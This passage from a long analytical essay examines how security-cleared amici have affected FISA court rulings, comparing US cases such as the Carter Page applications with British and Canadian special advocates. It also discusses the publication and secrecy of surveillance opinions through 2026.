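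Hogan approved the application for the FISA court in January 2016 without appointing an amicus, which he thought inappropriate because the request was urgent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted] a U.S. Person*. (The judiciary's figures for 2016 list no finding that an appointment was inappropriate, which is another reason to be wary of them.) Hogan knew that judges in Texas, Florida and New York had refused to allow the same collection in criminal cases, so he sent the question to the Court of Review, which appointed Marc Zwillinger as amicus.

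Zwillinger argued that the technology to avoid content already existed, because the government could stop recording after the first ten digits, the length of an American phone number. He also argued that any digits dialled later were content to the phone company, which does not use them to connect the call, and that the government could therefore never collect them with a pen register.

The three judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review rejected both arguments in *In re Certified Question of Law* (2016). They reasoned that recording only ten digits would not separate the content from the foreign number the investigators were after, because it would exclude both. A phone number, they said, is still dialling information even if the phone company isn't the one that uses it. They also worried that if the ban were read literally, a device would stop being a pen register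 whenever it picked up a PIN, so a judge couldn't know in advance whether she had the power to approve it. The court held that the statute allowed the collection and that the Fourth Amendment did not require a warrant for it.

FISA judges had approved the same collection since at least 2006, with the same general ban on using the content, so nothing changed for the FBI. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Courthouse News that the ban was "hollow protection" because outsiders could not check whether the government obeyed it.

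The government did gain a precedent. For ten years it had relied on orders that no higher court had reviewed, and now it had an appellate opinion with a broad statement about when foreign intelligence work needs no warrant. emptywheel's *The Government Uses FISCR Fast Track to Put Down Judges Rebellion* (2016) argues that the government used the new route to the Court of Review to get a ruling against the judges who had refused it in criminal cases. Hogan, not the government, sent the question up, and the Court of Review doesn't bind ordinary criminal courts, but the ruling's effect was much as the blog describes. People who feared that an opposing advocate would make secret law more respectable could fairly cite this case.

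The government did publish the opinion four months after the decision, so anyone who disagrees with it can at least see why Zwillinger lost.

### Which searches were for Americans

When Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, it required the agencies to submit their search rules to the FISA court every year. The rules had to include a procedure "whereby a record is kept of each United States person query term". A query term is whatever the agent types in, such as a name or phone number. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018* explains that the 2018 certifications were the first subject to these requirements. The FBI kept a record of every term but did not mark which ones concerned Americans.

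The U.S. government argued in its *Reply Brief* (2019) that keeping a record of every query term was enough, because the record necessarily included every American's term and the statute did not require labels. By the same reasoning, a hotel required to keep a record of each foreign guest could write down every guest's name without asking where they came from.

Judge James Boasberg of the FISA court appointed amici, who opposed the government on this and also objected that the search rules did not require agents to record why they were looking for an American. The Justice Department had found improper FBI searches in its audits and reported them to the court, which supported the second objection. In March 2017, for example, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its own buildings and computer systems, against its lawyers' advice.

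In October 2018 Boasberg ruled against the FBI on both grounds. He held that its records did not satisfy the new provision, and that its procedures, without adequate written reasons for searches, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The Brennan Center says he adopted the amici's position "in significant part".

The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) defended Boasberg's interpretation from the statute's text, history and purpose. At the hearing, Judge David Sentelle asked the government's lawyer whether the law required a record of every search involving an American. "That's not how we read it," the lawyer replied. Sentelle then had him read the provision aloud, and said "Exactly" when the lawyer reached the words about a record of "each United States person query term" (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 2019).

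In July 2019, the Court of Review agreed with Boasberg about the records. As Lawfare notes, it did not decide whether the FBI also had to document its reasons, so that part of his ruling had no appellate backing.

The FBI had to rewrite its procedures anyway, and Boasberg approved the new version that September. It required agents to record which search terms concerned Americans and to explain in writing why a search was justified before they read the contents of the results. In a December 2019 opinion, Boasberg noted that the FBI had made progress with the changes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

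The record-keeping rule matters because nobody can count the FBI's searches for Americans without one. Goitein used such counts to tell the Senate that the government ran more than 13,000 known searches for Americans' information in 2024. She added that the real number may be much higher, because the FBI did not track the searches it ran with one of its methods or record the factual basis for them.

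Better records did not quickly lead to better searches either. Goitein describes later violations involving protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress. Blakeway-Phillips (2025), summarising the court's review of a 2024 certification, writes that the government no longer reported baseless searches on the scale of those behind the 2018 ruling. Some FBI staff still repeatedly misapplied the standard. By then the FBI had changed its training and systems, and Congress had changed the law again, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from Boasberg's ruling.

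### The technique the FBI could not use

In January 2025 the FISA court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. According to ODNI (2025), the application raised novel or significant legal questions, and the court appointed an amicus to address them. ODNI published a redacted version of the court's opinion that July.

The FBI asked for an individual surveillance order. The court held that the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, "each of the facilities or places" the FBI wanted to watch.

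ODNI does not describe the amicus's argument in its announcement, so readers cannot tell whether the court adopted it. The amicus might have pointed out that the FBI's evidence did not cover every facility. But the word "each" is in the statute, so a judge or staff lawyer could have reached the same conclusion without the amicus.

The practical result is clearer than in the other cases, at least in the short term, because the FBI could not use the technique as it had proposed. ODNI mentions no appeal or revised application, but a denial doesn't stop the government from applying again with stronger evidence or a narrower request.

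A month later the court also refused the new Section 702 certification on drug trafficking. It approved an amended version on 9 April 2025, according to ODNI (2026). Amici were helping the court with the other certifications at about that time, but ODNI's announcement of the refusal doesn't mention one, so there is no good basis for crediting the refusal to an amicus.

### Counting the effects

| Dispute | Government lost | Approval with a new condition | Higher court ruled | Fuller reasoning, no new limit |
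|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches for evidence of ordinary crimes (2015) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Digits dialled after a call connects (2016) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Records of searches for Americans (2018–2019) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Classified technique (2025) | Yes | No | None announced | No |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The totals add up to more than four because the 2016 case counts both as an appeal and as fuller reasoning, and the 2018–2019 case counts both as a loss and as an appeal.

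The government lost two of the four cases, a high rate for a court that denied no application in full in 2024. Including the dispute over which companies count as providers would make the rate higher still, because the government lost that too before Congress changed the definition.

The two appeals are weaker evidence for the value of amici, because an amicus started neither of them. Hogan referred the 2016 question to the appeals court before anyone had argued against the government, and in 2018 the government appealed because it had lost. No amicus appealed in the 2015 case either, although Jeffress had lost a constitutional argument that another appeals court took seriously four years later.

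The table also leaves out work that doesn't fit these categories. In 2020 the FISA court asked David Kris to assess the FBI's plans to avoid repeating the errors in the Carter Page applications. In 2015 another amicus, Preston Burton, considered whether the NSA could temporarily keep old phone records after the bulk programme ended, and he agreed with the government. An advocate required to oppose the government could hardly have done that. Burton's agreement may still have been useful to the judge, because he was free to object.

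### What judges and amici have said about it

Hogan rejected Jeffress's main argument in his 2015 opinion, but he thanked her and called her written and oral arguments very informative. He evidently didn't think an amicus had to win to be useful. But judges are usually polite to lawyers who help them, and we can't tell from his thanks whether he would have imposed the reporting condition without her.

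In 2016, the Court of Review called one of Zwillinger's arguments "unconvincing" and explained why. That explanation is arguably better evidence of his usefulness than praise would have been. The FISA judges who had approved the same collection since 2006 had no opposing argument to answer.

Amici have mostly written about the law and said little about their own influence, though Jeffress recorded that Hogan and the court's staff explained the questions to her before she wrote her brief. In 2019 the amici praised the FISA court for carefully considering the statute and the government's arguments, but they were defending Boasberg's ruling on appeal and so had good reason to credit him rather than themselves.

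The Brennan Center was wary of treating the 2018 case as a success for oversight. It expected officials to present the case that way because Justice Department auditors had found the violations, amici had argued about them and judges had ordered changes. The violations had gone on for some time before any of that happened.

### Would the government have lost anyway?

Judges appoint amici in the cases they already find difficult, which makes the government's loss rate in those cases hard to interpret. Suppose the court hears ten applications that raise legal questions, and a judge appoints an amicus in the five that worry her most. If the government loses three of those five and one of the other five, its loss rate would be three times as high in the cases with an amicus, even if the amici hadn't affected any of the decisions.

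Selective publication also biases the sample, though it isn't obvious in which direction. The two FISA courts reported 25 amicus appointments over just seven of the years since 2015, and only a few of the resulting disputes are public in any detail. The government decides what to black out, and it can withhold an opinion longer if the legal question is closely tied to a secret method. The March 2026 opinion on Section 702, for example, was still secret in late October. Officials might prefer to hide defeats, but they might also publish some to show that the court is independent.

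A proper test of the effect of amici would involve randomly appointing them for half of a set of legal questions that judges found equally hard. Nobody has done this. The closest comparison is between the court's treatment of Section 702 in years with an amicus and in years without one.

The FISA court has ruled against the government both with and without an amicus. In 2011 Judge Bates found part of the programme unconstitutional, although no lawyer argued against the government. In 2017 Judge Rosemary Collyer approved broader searches for Americans' communications without an amicus. emptywheel argues that an amicus could have shown her that the government's solution did not do what she believed it did. That is plausible, but Judge Hogan had an amicus in 2015 and still approved the FBI's searches.

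The 2015 and 2018 reviews are the most useful to compare, because amici challenged the FBI's searches in both and got opposite results. Between the two reviews, Congress had written the record-keeping requirement, and audits had found improper searches on a large scale. Hogan had thought in 2015 that the risk to Americans was remote, but that was much harder to believe by 2018. Better facts and a more specific statute probably did more to change the result than better advocacy. An amicus could not have provided either, because she cannot audit the FBI or amend the law.

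The amici probably mattered more on appeal. When the government appeals a FISA court ruling, the judge who made it can't defend it, so without an amicus only the side that wants it reversed has to appear. In 2002, in the Court of Review's first case, the government was the only party and won, though civil liberties groups and defence lawyers filed briefs from outside the case. In 2019 the amici had access to the file and could defend Boasberg's ruling in a classified hearing. Sentelle might have read the statute the same way without them, but this was the only stage in the four disputes where the government would otherwise have argued alone against a decision that protected Americans.

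Published rulings also can't show an amicus's effect when the government decides not to fight. That may have happened in the two 2019 cases where the government backed away once the court mentioned an amicus, before any amicus had argued. Officials may have had other reasons, such as an investigation that no longer needed the order. But if they gave up because they expected an amicus to win, these two cases show the amicus system's clearest effect.

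## What a security-cleared advocate can contest

Even in the right case, an amicus may be of little help to the judge without the right documents. In the disputes about dialled digits and the FBI's search records, the amici mostly needed the statute, the government's brief and a description of what the FBI was doing. But most FISA applications depend on whether the government has described a particular person accurately, and an amicus has no client who can tell her what the FBI got wrong.

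### What an amicus may see

The U.S. Code gives an appointed amicus access to legal precedents, the application or certification, and other materials that the court considers relevant to her duties. So the judge largely decides how much she sees. She can read classified material only as far as national security allows, and the government doesn't have to give her anything privileged. The 2024 limit on issues can also reduce what she sees, because fewer materials may be relevant to a narrow question.

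When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review appointed Zwillinger as amicus in 2016, it attached a list of materials to its order and told the clerk to make them available to him. Its security rules treated him as court personnel. This access worked well enough for a question about a statute. But a court can share only what it has, and the FISA court normally has an agent's sworn application, not the FBI's investigative file. If the agent leaves something out, an amicus could read everything the judge has and still miss it.

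Goitein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, complains that amici have too little access to the underlying materials. She supports the Lee-Welch amendment, which would let them see exculpatory material, meaning evidence the government holds that weakens its own case. The amendment would also require court-approved procedures for checking the government's submissions. The surveillance of Carter Page is a good test of these ideas, because investigators later compared what the FBI knew with what it told the court.

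### Four applications to watch one man

Page was a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. That July the FBI began investigating whether anyone on the campaign was coordinating with Russian interference in the election. In August its lawyers considered the evidence for a FISA order on Page a "close call" and did not apply. On 19 September the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The reports alleged that Page had secretly met two powerful Russians in Moscow and was a go-between in a conspiracy. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told the Senate that officials later said Steele's reports had "pushed" the request for an order "over the line" (Horowitz 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

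The FISA court approved the first application in October 2016 and renewals in January, April and June 2017. Four different judges handled the applications, and none appointed an amicus. The orders covered about eleven months, and the government never charged Page with a crime.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (December 2019) identified seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all seven in every renewal and added ten more, for a total of seventeen. Together, the errors made the evidence look stronger than it was. The review found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the order, or that the case agents had committed intentional misconduct, but it did not find their explanations satisfactory.

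The inspector general did not speculate about whether accurate applications would have failed. But in January 2020 the court disclosed the Justice Department's view that the government had lacked sufficient evidence to establish probable cause in at least the last two applications.

### What an amicus could have caught

Even a sharp outsider might have missed one omission. Page had been an approved "operational contact" for another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, and the FBI cited some of those same dealings as evidence against him. The Justice Department lawyer drafting the first application asked the case agent whether Page had any such relationship with another agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the other agency had sent the FBI the correct dates the month before. An amicus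 who asked the same question would presumably have got the same inaccurate answer.

In April and May 2017 Page told reporters that he had helped US agencies in the past. The FBI supervisor who was due to swear to the final renewal wanted a definite answer on this before signing. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, obtained an email from the other agency, inserted the words "not a source" and sent it to the supervisor, who relied on it. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement.

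The treatment of Steele's main source would have given an amicus more to work with. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed this person, whose account contradicted Steele's reports on important points, including the alleged meeting between Page and the head of a Russian oil company. The last two renewals mentioned the interview only briefly, describing the source as "truthful and cooperative" and omitting the contradictions. A careful reader might well ask why an application would call a witness truthful without reporting what the witness said.

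| Problem | What might have raised suspicion | Where the proof was |
|---|---|---|
| Page's relationship with another US agency | His press interviews in April and May 2017 | Information the agency had sent the FBI |
| Contradictions between Steele and his main source | The renewals praised the source but did not report the account | The FBI's interview records |
| An inflated description of Steele's past reporting | The claim that courts had used it, which an amicus could have asked about | Steele's FBI handler |
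| Omitted denials by Page and another campaign adviser | Page's public denials, which the first application did report | The FBI's secret recordings |
| The claim that Steele had not given his information directly to Yahoo News | Steele's admission in a court filing, known to some FBI officials in 2017 | The court filing and the FBI's supporting papers |

Judging by the inspector general's descriptions, an amicus could not have proved any of the seventeen errors from the application alone. By the final renewal, she might have caught two, about Page's past relationship and Yahoo News, if she had also searched newspapers and court records. For almost all the others, she would have needed the FBI's recordings, interview notes and informant files, or a conversation with Page, who knew whom he had met and which agency he had helped.

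An amicus could still have argued that the evidence as it stood fell short of probable cause. The first application relied entirely on Steele's uncorroborated reports for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election, and a footnote disclosed that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign. The argument was decent and might have made a judge more cautious. But a senior Justice Department lawyer had already pressed the concern about Steele's political backing, which led to the footnote, and the FBI still wanted to go ahead.

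More senior officials than usual, including the Deputy Attorney General, reviewed the first application, but they all relied on what the FBI's investigators had told them. One more reader with the same document would probably have made little difference.

The reformers' proposal to give amici exculpatory material would help only if someone in the FBI recognised the material as exculpatory. Some agents told the inspector general that they had not realised the omitted information was relevant, or had not thought it significant. If those agents had chosen the papers for an amicus, they might have left out the same information. The 2024 rule that applications must include exculpatory information has the same weakness.

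An amicus who could search the whole file would not depend on the agents' judgement, but this would be a much bigger change. The file might identify informants, and even Justice Department lawyers had lacked some of the informant information they needed, so Horowitz recommended giving them better access. His investigators examined more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred witnesses to find the errors. No amicus could do that while an application was waiting. She might have time to read the file on the informant whose claims matter most, and in Page's case that would have caught many of the errors.

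### Checking the other applications

The inspector general next examined whether other applications had similar faults. FBI policy requires a "Woods file" for each application, containing a document to support every factual statement. The inspector general's auditors picked 29 applications from eight FBI field offices, and the FBI could not find the supporting documents for four of them (Axios, *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application*, 2020). All 29 had errors or missing files (Gordon, *Summary*, 2020). The Washington Post later reported 209 errors in total, about seven per application. The Justice Department considered four of the 209 material.

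emptywheel's *DOJ's Accounting of Its FISA Errors Cannot Be Compared* (2020) warns against comparing the findings on the Page case with those on the other files. That comparison would be a weak basis for concluding either that the Page case was typical, because every file had problems, or that it was unusual, because so few of the errors mattered. The article also says the department disputed some of the errors the auditors had found.

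The auditors also mainly checked whether statements in an application matched the documents behind them, while the Page investigators looked at what else the FBI knew. Under the Woods procedures, an agent who repeats an informant's claim has to show that the informant made it, but not that it is true. An application could therefore pass the check while relying on an informant who had invented everything. A count of four material errors in 29 applications is mildly reassuring about misquotations and wrong dates, but we can infer very little from it about omissions.

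The same is true of an amicus. If she had been given the Woods file in Page's case, she could have found that the FBI's own papers undercut its claim about Yahoo News, but she would have needed the wider case file to find the recorded denials.

### What the court did, and what it asked Kris to do

The court's presiding judge responded to the inspector general's report eight days after it came out, in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (Collyer, 2019). She wrote that FBI staff had given the Justice Department false information and withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case, and she ordered the government to explain how it would prevent this from happening again. The government answered on 10 January 2020 with revised forms and better training, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

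That day her successor, James Boasberg, appointed David Kris to help assess the answer. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing An Amicus Curiae* (2020) gave him three weeks to send written views. Some Republicans objected because Kris had publicly defended the Page applications in 2018. But he told the court that the FBI's plan did not go far enough. He wanted agents who had worked on the investigation, rather than supervisors at headquarters, to swear to the facts. He also wanted Justice Department lawyers to do more checks, including for omissions.

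Boasberg accepted much of this. Georgetown Law's *Document Links* describes his March 2020 opinion as a framework for holding the Justice Department and the FBI to the heightened duties of an ex parte proceeding. He barred staff under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from helping with applications, and ordered five progress reports by early July. But he acknowledged limits on his authority, which emptywheel's *Amid Discussions of FISA Reform James Boasberg Pushes for Greater Reform* (2020) reads as a sign that further change would need Congress. The department later told the court that it had adopted many of Kris's recommendations in its corrective measures.

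Kris was well suited to the job because he had once run the division that files FISA applications. He didn't need to know anything about a particular suspect to judge whether a form or a review was likely to work. The inspector general had already found the errors, so Kris's success is good evidence that an amicus can improve the rules for checking facts, but not that an amicus can check the facts.

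### British special advocates, who have someone to ask

British special advocates have an advantage over FISA amici because each acts in the interests of a particular person who knows the case exists. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how Britain reviewed deportations based on secret evidence. A special advocate can argue that the government should disclose more of the closed material and can challenge the rest in a closed hearing.

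A special advocate can talk freely to the excluded person only until she reads the closed material. After that, she needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him, and the government gets notice of her request and can object. Special advocates have seldom asked for permission, partly because a proposed question may show the government's lawyers where the advocate thinks the case is weak.

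Suppose the closed file contains an allegation that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 3 May. The man was in hospital that day and could easily prove it, but nobody has told him about the allegation. The special advocate can point out that the informant is unreliable or that the date appears in only one report. She doesn't know that the man was in hospital, and she can't ask him where he was.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with this problem in *AF (No 3)* in June 2009. AF was one of three men under control orders, which let the Home Secretary impose severe restrictions on terrorism suspects without convicting them. The case against AF was largely secret. The government argued that a hearing could be fair without disclosure if nothing the suspect said could change the outcome. Lord Phillips doubted that a judge could often be confident of that.

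Nine judges agreed that the government must tell the person enough about the allegations for him to give his special advocate "effective instructions". It could still withhold its sources and the details of its evidence. But if it gave him only general assertions and the case depended decisively on closed material, the hearing would be unfair, however strong that material looked. The judges were following a European Court ruling from that February. Lord Hoffmann thought the ruling was wrong and agreed only because Britain was bound to follow it.

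The ruling forced the Home Secretary to choose between disclosure and giving up the order, and in AF's case the government gave up the order. But in 2011 the Supreme Court held in *Tariq* that the government did not have to meet the same standard in an employment claim about security vetting.

Special advocates have been among the harshest critics of the system. Ian Macdonald resigned in 2004 because he thought his role lent respectability to detaining foreign suspects indefinitely without trial. When the government proposed extending closed hearings to ordinary civil claims in 2011, fifty-seven special advocates called such hearings "inherently unfair". They complained about the ban on communication, late disclosure and the practical difficulty of calling their own witnesses. Parliament still approved the extension in 2013.

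Official reviewers have been more divided. In 2005 the House of Commons Constitutional Affairs Committee wanted easier communication and more support for special advocates, and the government then set up an office to help them. In 2007 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights used the word "Kafkaesque" after hearing from several special advocates. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the civil procedure in 2022, broadly supported it but also recommended better resources and training.

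The critics have the better evidence on communication, since they have tried to do the job without it. Special advocates still sometimes catch factual errors. In 2006 one noticed that the Home Office had given inconsistent secret accounts of the same false passport in two immigration cases, but only because the advocate happened to be acting in both and had seen both files. A FISA amicus with repeat appointments might occasionally catch an error the same way.

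### Canada, and access to the original notes

Canadian judges used to review secret immigration evidence without a special advocate. Ministers could sign a security certificate declaring that a foreigner was a danger, and a Federal Court judge then decided whether the certificate was reasonable, partly on evidence the person could not see. Adil Charkaoui and two other men challenged the procedure, and in February 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that it violated the right to a fair hearing.

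The Supreme Court accepted in *Charkaoui* that Federal Court judges were independent and tried hard to test the evidence, but it objected that a judge could not make up for the missing challenge and counter-evidence of someone who knew the case. This answers the argument that a closed court can test the government by itself. The Supreme Court also cited the British special advocates, and an older Canadian review body that had used cleared lawyers, to show that less drastic arrangements were possible. It gave Parliament a year to change the law.

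The scheme that began in February 2008 lets special advocates dispute the government's claims of secrecy, challenge the reliability of closed evidence and cross-examine government witnesses. As in Britain, once they have read the secret material, they need a judge's permission to discuss the case with anyone.

A second *Charkaoui* ruling, in June 2008, may have mattered as much as the first. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service had been destroying its original interview notes after summarising them. The Supreme Court held that the Service had to keep the notes and give the reviewing judge all the information it held about the person. Special advocates could then compare the summaries with the original notes, which nobody outside the FBI could do in Page's case.

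Its value soon became clear in the case of Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee. In 2009 it emerged that the intelligence service had not told the court about an informant's lie-detector results. The judge ordered the service to give the special advocates the informant's file. The judge saw more of the evidence but still upheld the certificate in 2010. Harkat appealed, and in 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the new scheme. It also said that the person named in a certificate must receive enough information to instruct his lawyers, and that judges should be generous in allowing special advocates to communicate.

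Ministers issued new certificates against five men in 2008, and three of the certificates eventually failed. Charkaoui's collapsed in 2009 because ministers withdrew evidence rather than disclose it to him. Five cases are too few to show how much difference the special advocates made, and some of the evidence was old. Still, for disputes about facts, the Canadian record is more encouraging than the American one, probably because Canadian advocates see the underlying file and the person concerned already knows the broad accusation.

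Congress could copy the access to files but could not easily copy the disclosure to the target, because telling Page what the FBI suspected in October 2016 would have defeated the surveillance. An amicus will therefore never hear from the target, who in Page's case was the one witness who could have corrected several of the errors straight away.

### When an argument about law depends on facts

The cases partly support having amici argue about the law and leaving the facts to auditors. In the 2019 appeal over search records, the amici could rely on the words of the statute, which no secret file could have changed.

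Other legal arguments depend on facts that only the government has. Zwillinger lost partly because the judges thought investigators needed digits dialled after the tenth. In 2015 Hogan relied on the FBI's assurance that its searches in ordinary criminal cases almost never turned up Section 702 material, and Jeffress had no independent way to test that claim. Whether a search is "reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment is a legal question, but the answer can depend on how often agents search and what they find.

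Arguments about what a rule means usually need less outside information than disputes about what happened, but an argument about whether a rule is reasonable can need a great deal. In the case of the phone-records programme, an amicus with only the government's application could have argued from the first day that the records weren't "relevant". But she could not have learned from the application that the NSA would compare incoming records with thousands of phone numbers that did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. The judges didn't know that either until the Justice Department told them in January 2009.

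## Whether review in secret can replace publication

Even if an amicus sees the right documents, argues the right point and wins, the public may not learn that the government lost. The ruling is classified when the judge signs it, and officials from the government, the losing side, then decide when anyone else may read it and how much they may see.

### The duty to publish, and its deadline

The USA Freedom Act of 2015, which created the amici, also requires the Director of National Intelligence to review each decision of the FISA court or the Court of Review that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable (50 U.S.C. § 1872). The Director consults the Attorney General and may black out passages. If publication would endanger national security or expose a secret source or method, the Director can withhold the whole opinion, but must then publish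 an unclassified summary of the legal interpretation, written by the Attorney General.

This is roughly the distinction between secret fact and secret law. Officials may hide names and methods for as long as they need to, but the public should at least get the gist of the rule. The weakness is that the same officials decide which interpretations are significant and what goes into a summary. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge to Secrecy* objects that no court takes part in the review and that the government has refused to apply the duty to opinions from before June 2015. On the government's reading, officials never had to publish anything the court decided in its first 37 years, including the phone-records orders.

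The 2015 Act set no deadline. Senators and journalists now cite a 180-day limit. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) links it to H.R. 6172, the failed 2020 bill that carried the Lee-Leahy amendment, but the limit became law four years later, when RISAA added it to the 2015 duty. Congress set no penalty for missing it.

### The attempt to win a right to read the opinions

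If the Constitution gave the public a right to read the FISA court's opinions, a judge could decide what the government may withhold. The ACLU first asked the court for rulings in August 2007, seeking the decisions that had limited the Bush administration's wiretapping programme. The court refused. Its refusal was its third public ruling in 29 years, according to ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret*.

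The ACLU tried again within days of the Snowden leak. It says that it and a Yale Law School clinic asked for the opinions on Section 215 in June 2013, and for those on bulk collection of other data, such as internet and location records, in November. In October 2016 the ACLU asked for every novel or significant opinion issued between the September 2001 attacks and June 2015. It argued that the First Amendment gives the public a qualified right to judges' legal opinions, and that the government may black out only what it has a compelling reason to hide.

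The courts took years to decide whether they could consider these requests. A FISA court judge dismissed one in January 2017. Later that year the court revived it, in what the ACLU reported was the first decision issued by all its judges together. Early in 2020 the FISA court ruled that there was no such constitutional right, reasoning that it is a specialised national security court. Within months both it and the Court of Review held that they had no jurisdiction to consider such a request.

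The ACLU took the case to the Supreme Court in April 2021. Eight former officials supported it, including James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence at the time of the Snowden leak, and John Brennan, a former head of the CIA. The government replied that people could use the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bloomberg's *ACLU Rejected on Access to Secret Court's Surveillance Opinions* (2021), it cited a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation that had led to the release of more than 70 FISA court orders and opinions. The ACLU answered that the Act leaves agencies wide discretion to withhold information. According to Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret*, the Justice Department also argued that only the executive branch may release a classified opinion.

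On 1 November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States*. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor.

A refusal to hear a case doesn't settle the question, so the Supreme Court could still recognise the right. For now, the FISA court says it cannot consider requests from the public. That leaves the 2015 duty, which the executive branch carries out itself, and the Freedom of Information Act, under which an ordinary judge can at least make an agency explain its refusal.

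### A definition with its subject missing

Partial publication can reveal that a legal definition has a limit without revealing where the limit is. For Section 702 surveillance, the government could direct an "electronic communication service provider" to hand over a target's messages. One company objected that it was not such a provider. The FISA court agreed in 2022, and the Court of Review upheld the ruling in 2023. Officials published both opinions but blacked out the company's name and the kind of service it offered.

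Closed review had worked well up to this point. A company with lawyers had contested the government's reading of a statute and won twice. The government then asked Congress to change the law, as critics of secret law say it should. Congress wanted to avoid naming the classified type of company, so in RISAA it extended the definition to roughly any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

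The Justice Department assured the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it applies the new definition only to the services the court had put off limits, a small part of what the power allows, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which summarises a report by the Board's staff. That may well be true, but a later Attorney General could drop the policy, and outsiders can't check it because they don't officially know which services the court meant.

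Senator Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee in 2024, tried to turn the assurance into law. His proposal would have limited the new definition to the type of provider at issue in the court's opinions, but the passages identifying that type were classified and blacked out in the public versions. Critics therefore called the proposal secret law. It closely fits the usual definition, since the limit would have been binding and the companies it affected could not have read it.

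Even so, Warner's version would probably have been better than the law Congress had already passed. Under RISAA's wording, the government could plausibly have sent a directive to a landlord who runs the internet connection in an office block. Under Warner's, she could have challenged the directive before a FISA judge, who could read the full opinions and see that they had nothing to do with landlords. She would have been safe, though she would not have known it in advance. A secret limit on a public power does less harm than a secret extension of one, such as the phone-records orders.

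The critics' stronger objection is that once Congress has defined one term by pointing to a classified document, it can do the same with a term that widens the government's powers. Congress did not adopt the proposal. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a narrower definition among the options. That definition was in a pending bill (S. 3893) that would also require warrants for searches.

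### What is known about the opinion of 17 March 2026

The public can at least read redacted versions of the provider opinions, but it has seen none of the opinion the FISA court issued on 17 March 2026, when the court approved another year of collection under Section 702. People outside the government know about that opinion only from legislators' guarded remarks and newspaper reports.

The reports concern a tool for filtering search results. Suppose an analyst searches the stored messages for a foreign naval officer, gets five thousand results, and then uses a menu to show only those that include Anna K., the invented shipping clerk. She gets much the same messages as if she had typed Anna K.'s name into the search box. According to IBTimes UK, the *New York Times* reported in April that the court considered such filtering a search for the American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the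 filters. *Wired* reported that analysts had used the filters without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires for such searches.

If so, this repeats the 2018 dispute in a different form. The FBI lost that case because it did not record which searches were for Americans, and filtered results would also have been missing from the new records. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, points out that unlogged searches would also be missing from audits and the yearly totals. The FBI's published count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of that fall might reflect changes in what agents recorded, but no one can estimate how much without knowing how often they used the filters.

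| Claim about the March opinion | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The court issued it on 17 March | A letter from the Senate intelligence committee's leaders | Confirmed |
| It allows collection for another year | Statements by legislators and their aides | Confirmed, though the order is unpublished |
| It describes serious violations of Americans' rights | Senator Wyden, who has read it | One reader's description |
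| It objects to the filters and orders changes | Newspaper reports, partly from an unnamed source | Reported only |
| The Justice Department appealed | Newspaper reports | Reported only, with no known outcome |

Wyden opposes the programme in its present form, so his description needs support from elsewhere, and it has a little. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, read the opinion in April and wrote that it "raises serious concerns" about how the FBI used Section 702. Massie, like Wyden, favours tighter limits on surveillance. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the intelligence committee, accused Wyden of "distorting highly classified material in public" but did not say what Wyden had got wrong.

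According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Oversight Board's staff wrote that the Justice Department had itself concluded that narrowing results in this way should count as a separate search, and that the FBI now records and restricts it accordingly. This doesn't fit easily with the reports, because it would be odd for the department to accept the principle and appeal against it. The appeal may concern other agencies' tools, the order to rebuild them, or a different part of the ruling. Anyone with the opinion could probably check this in a few minutes.

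### A debate about a ruling that nobody could quote

The Justice Department gave Congress the opinion in April, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire on the 20th. In a Senate speech that month, *FISA* (2026), Wyden asked how Congress could renew the law while an appeal was pending "and nobody knows what reforms are actually needed".

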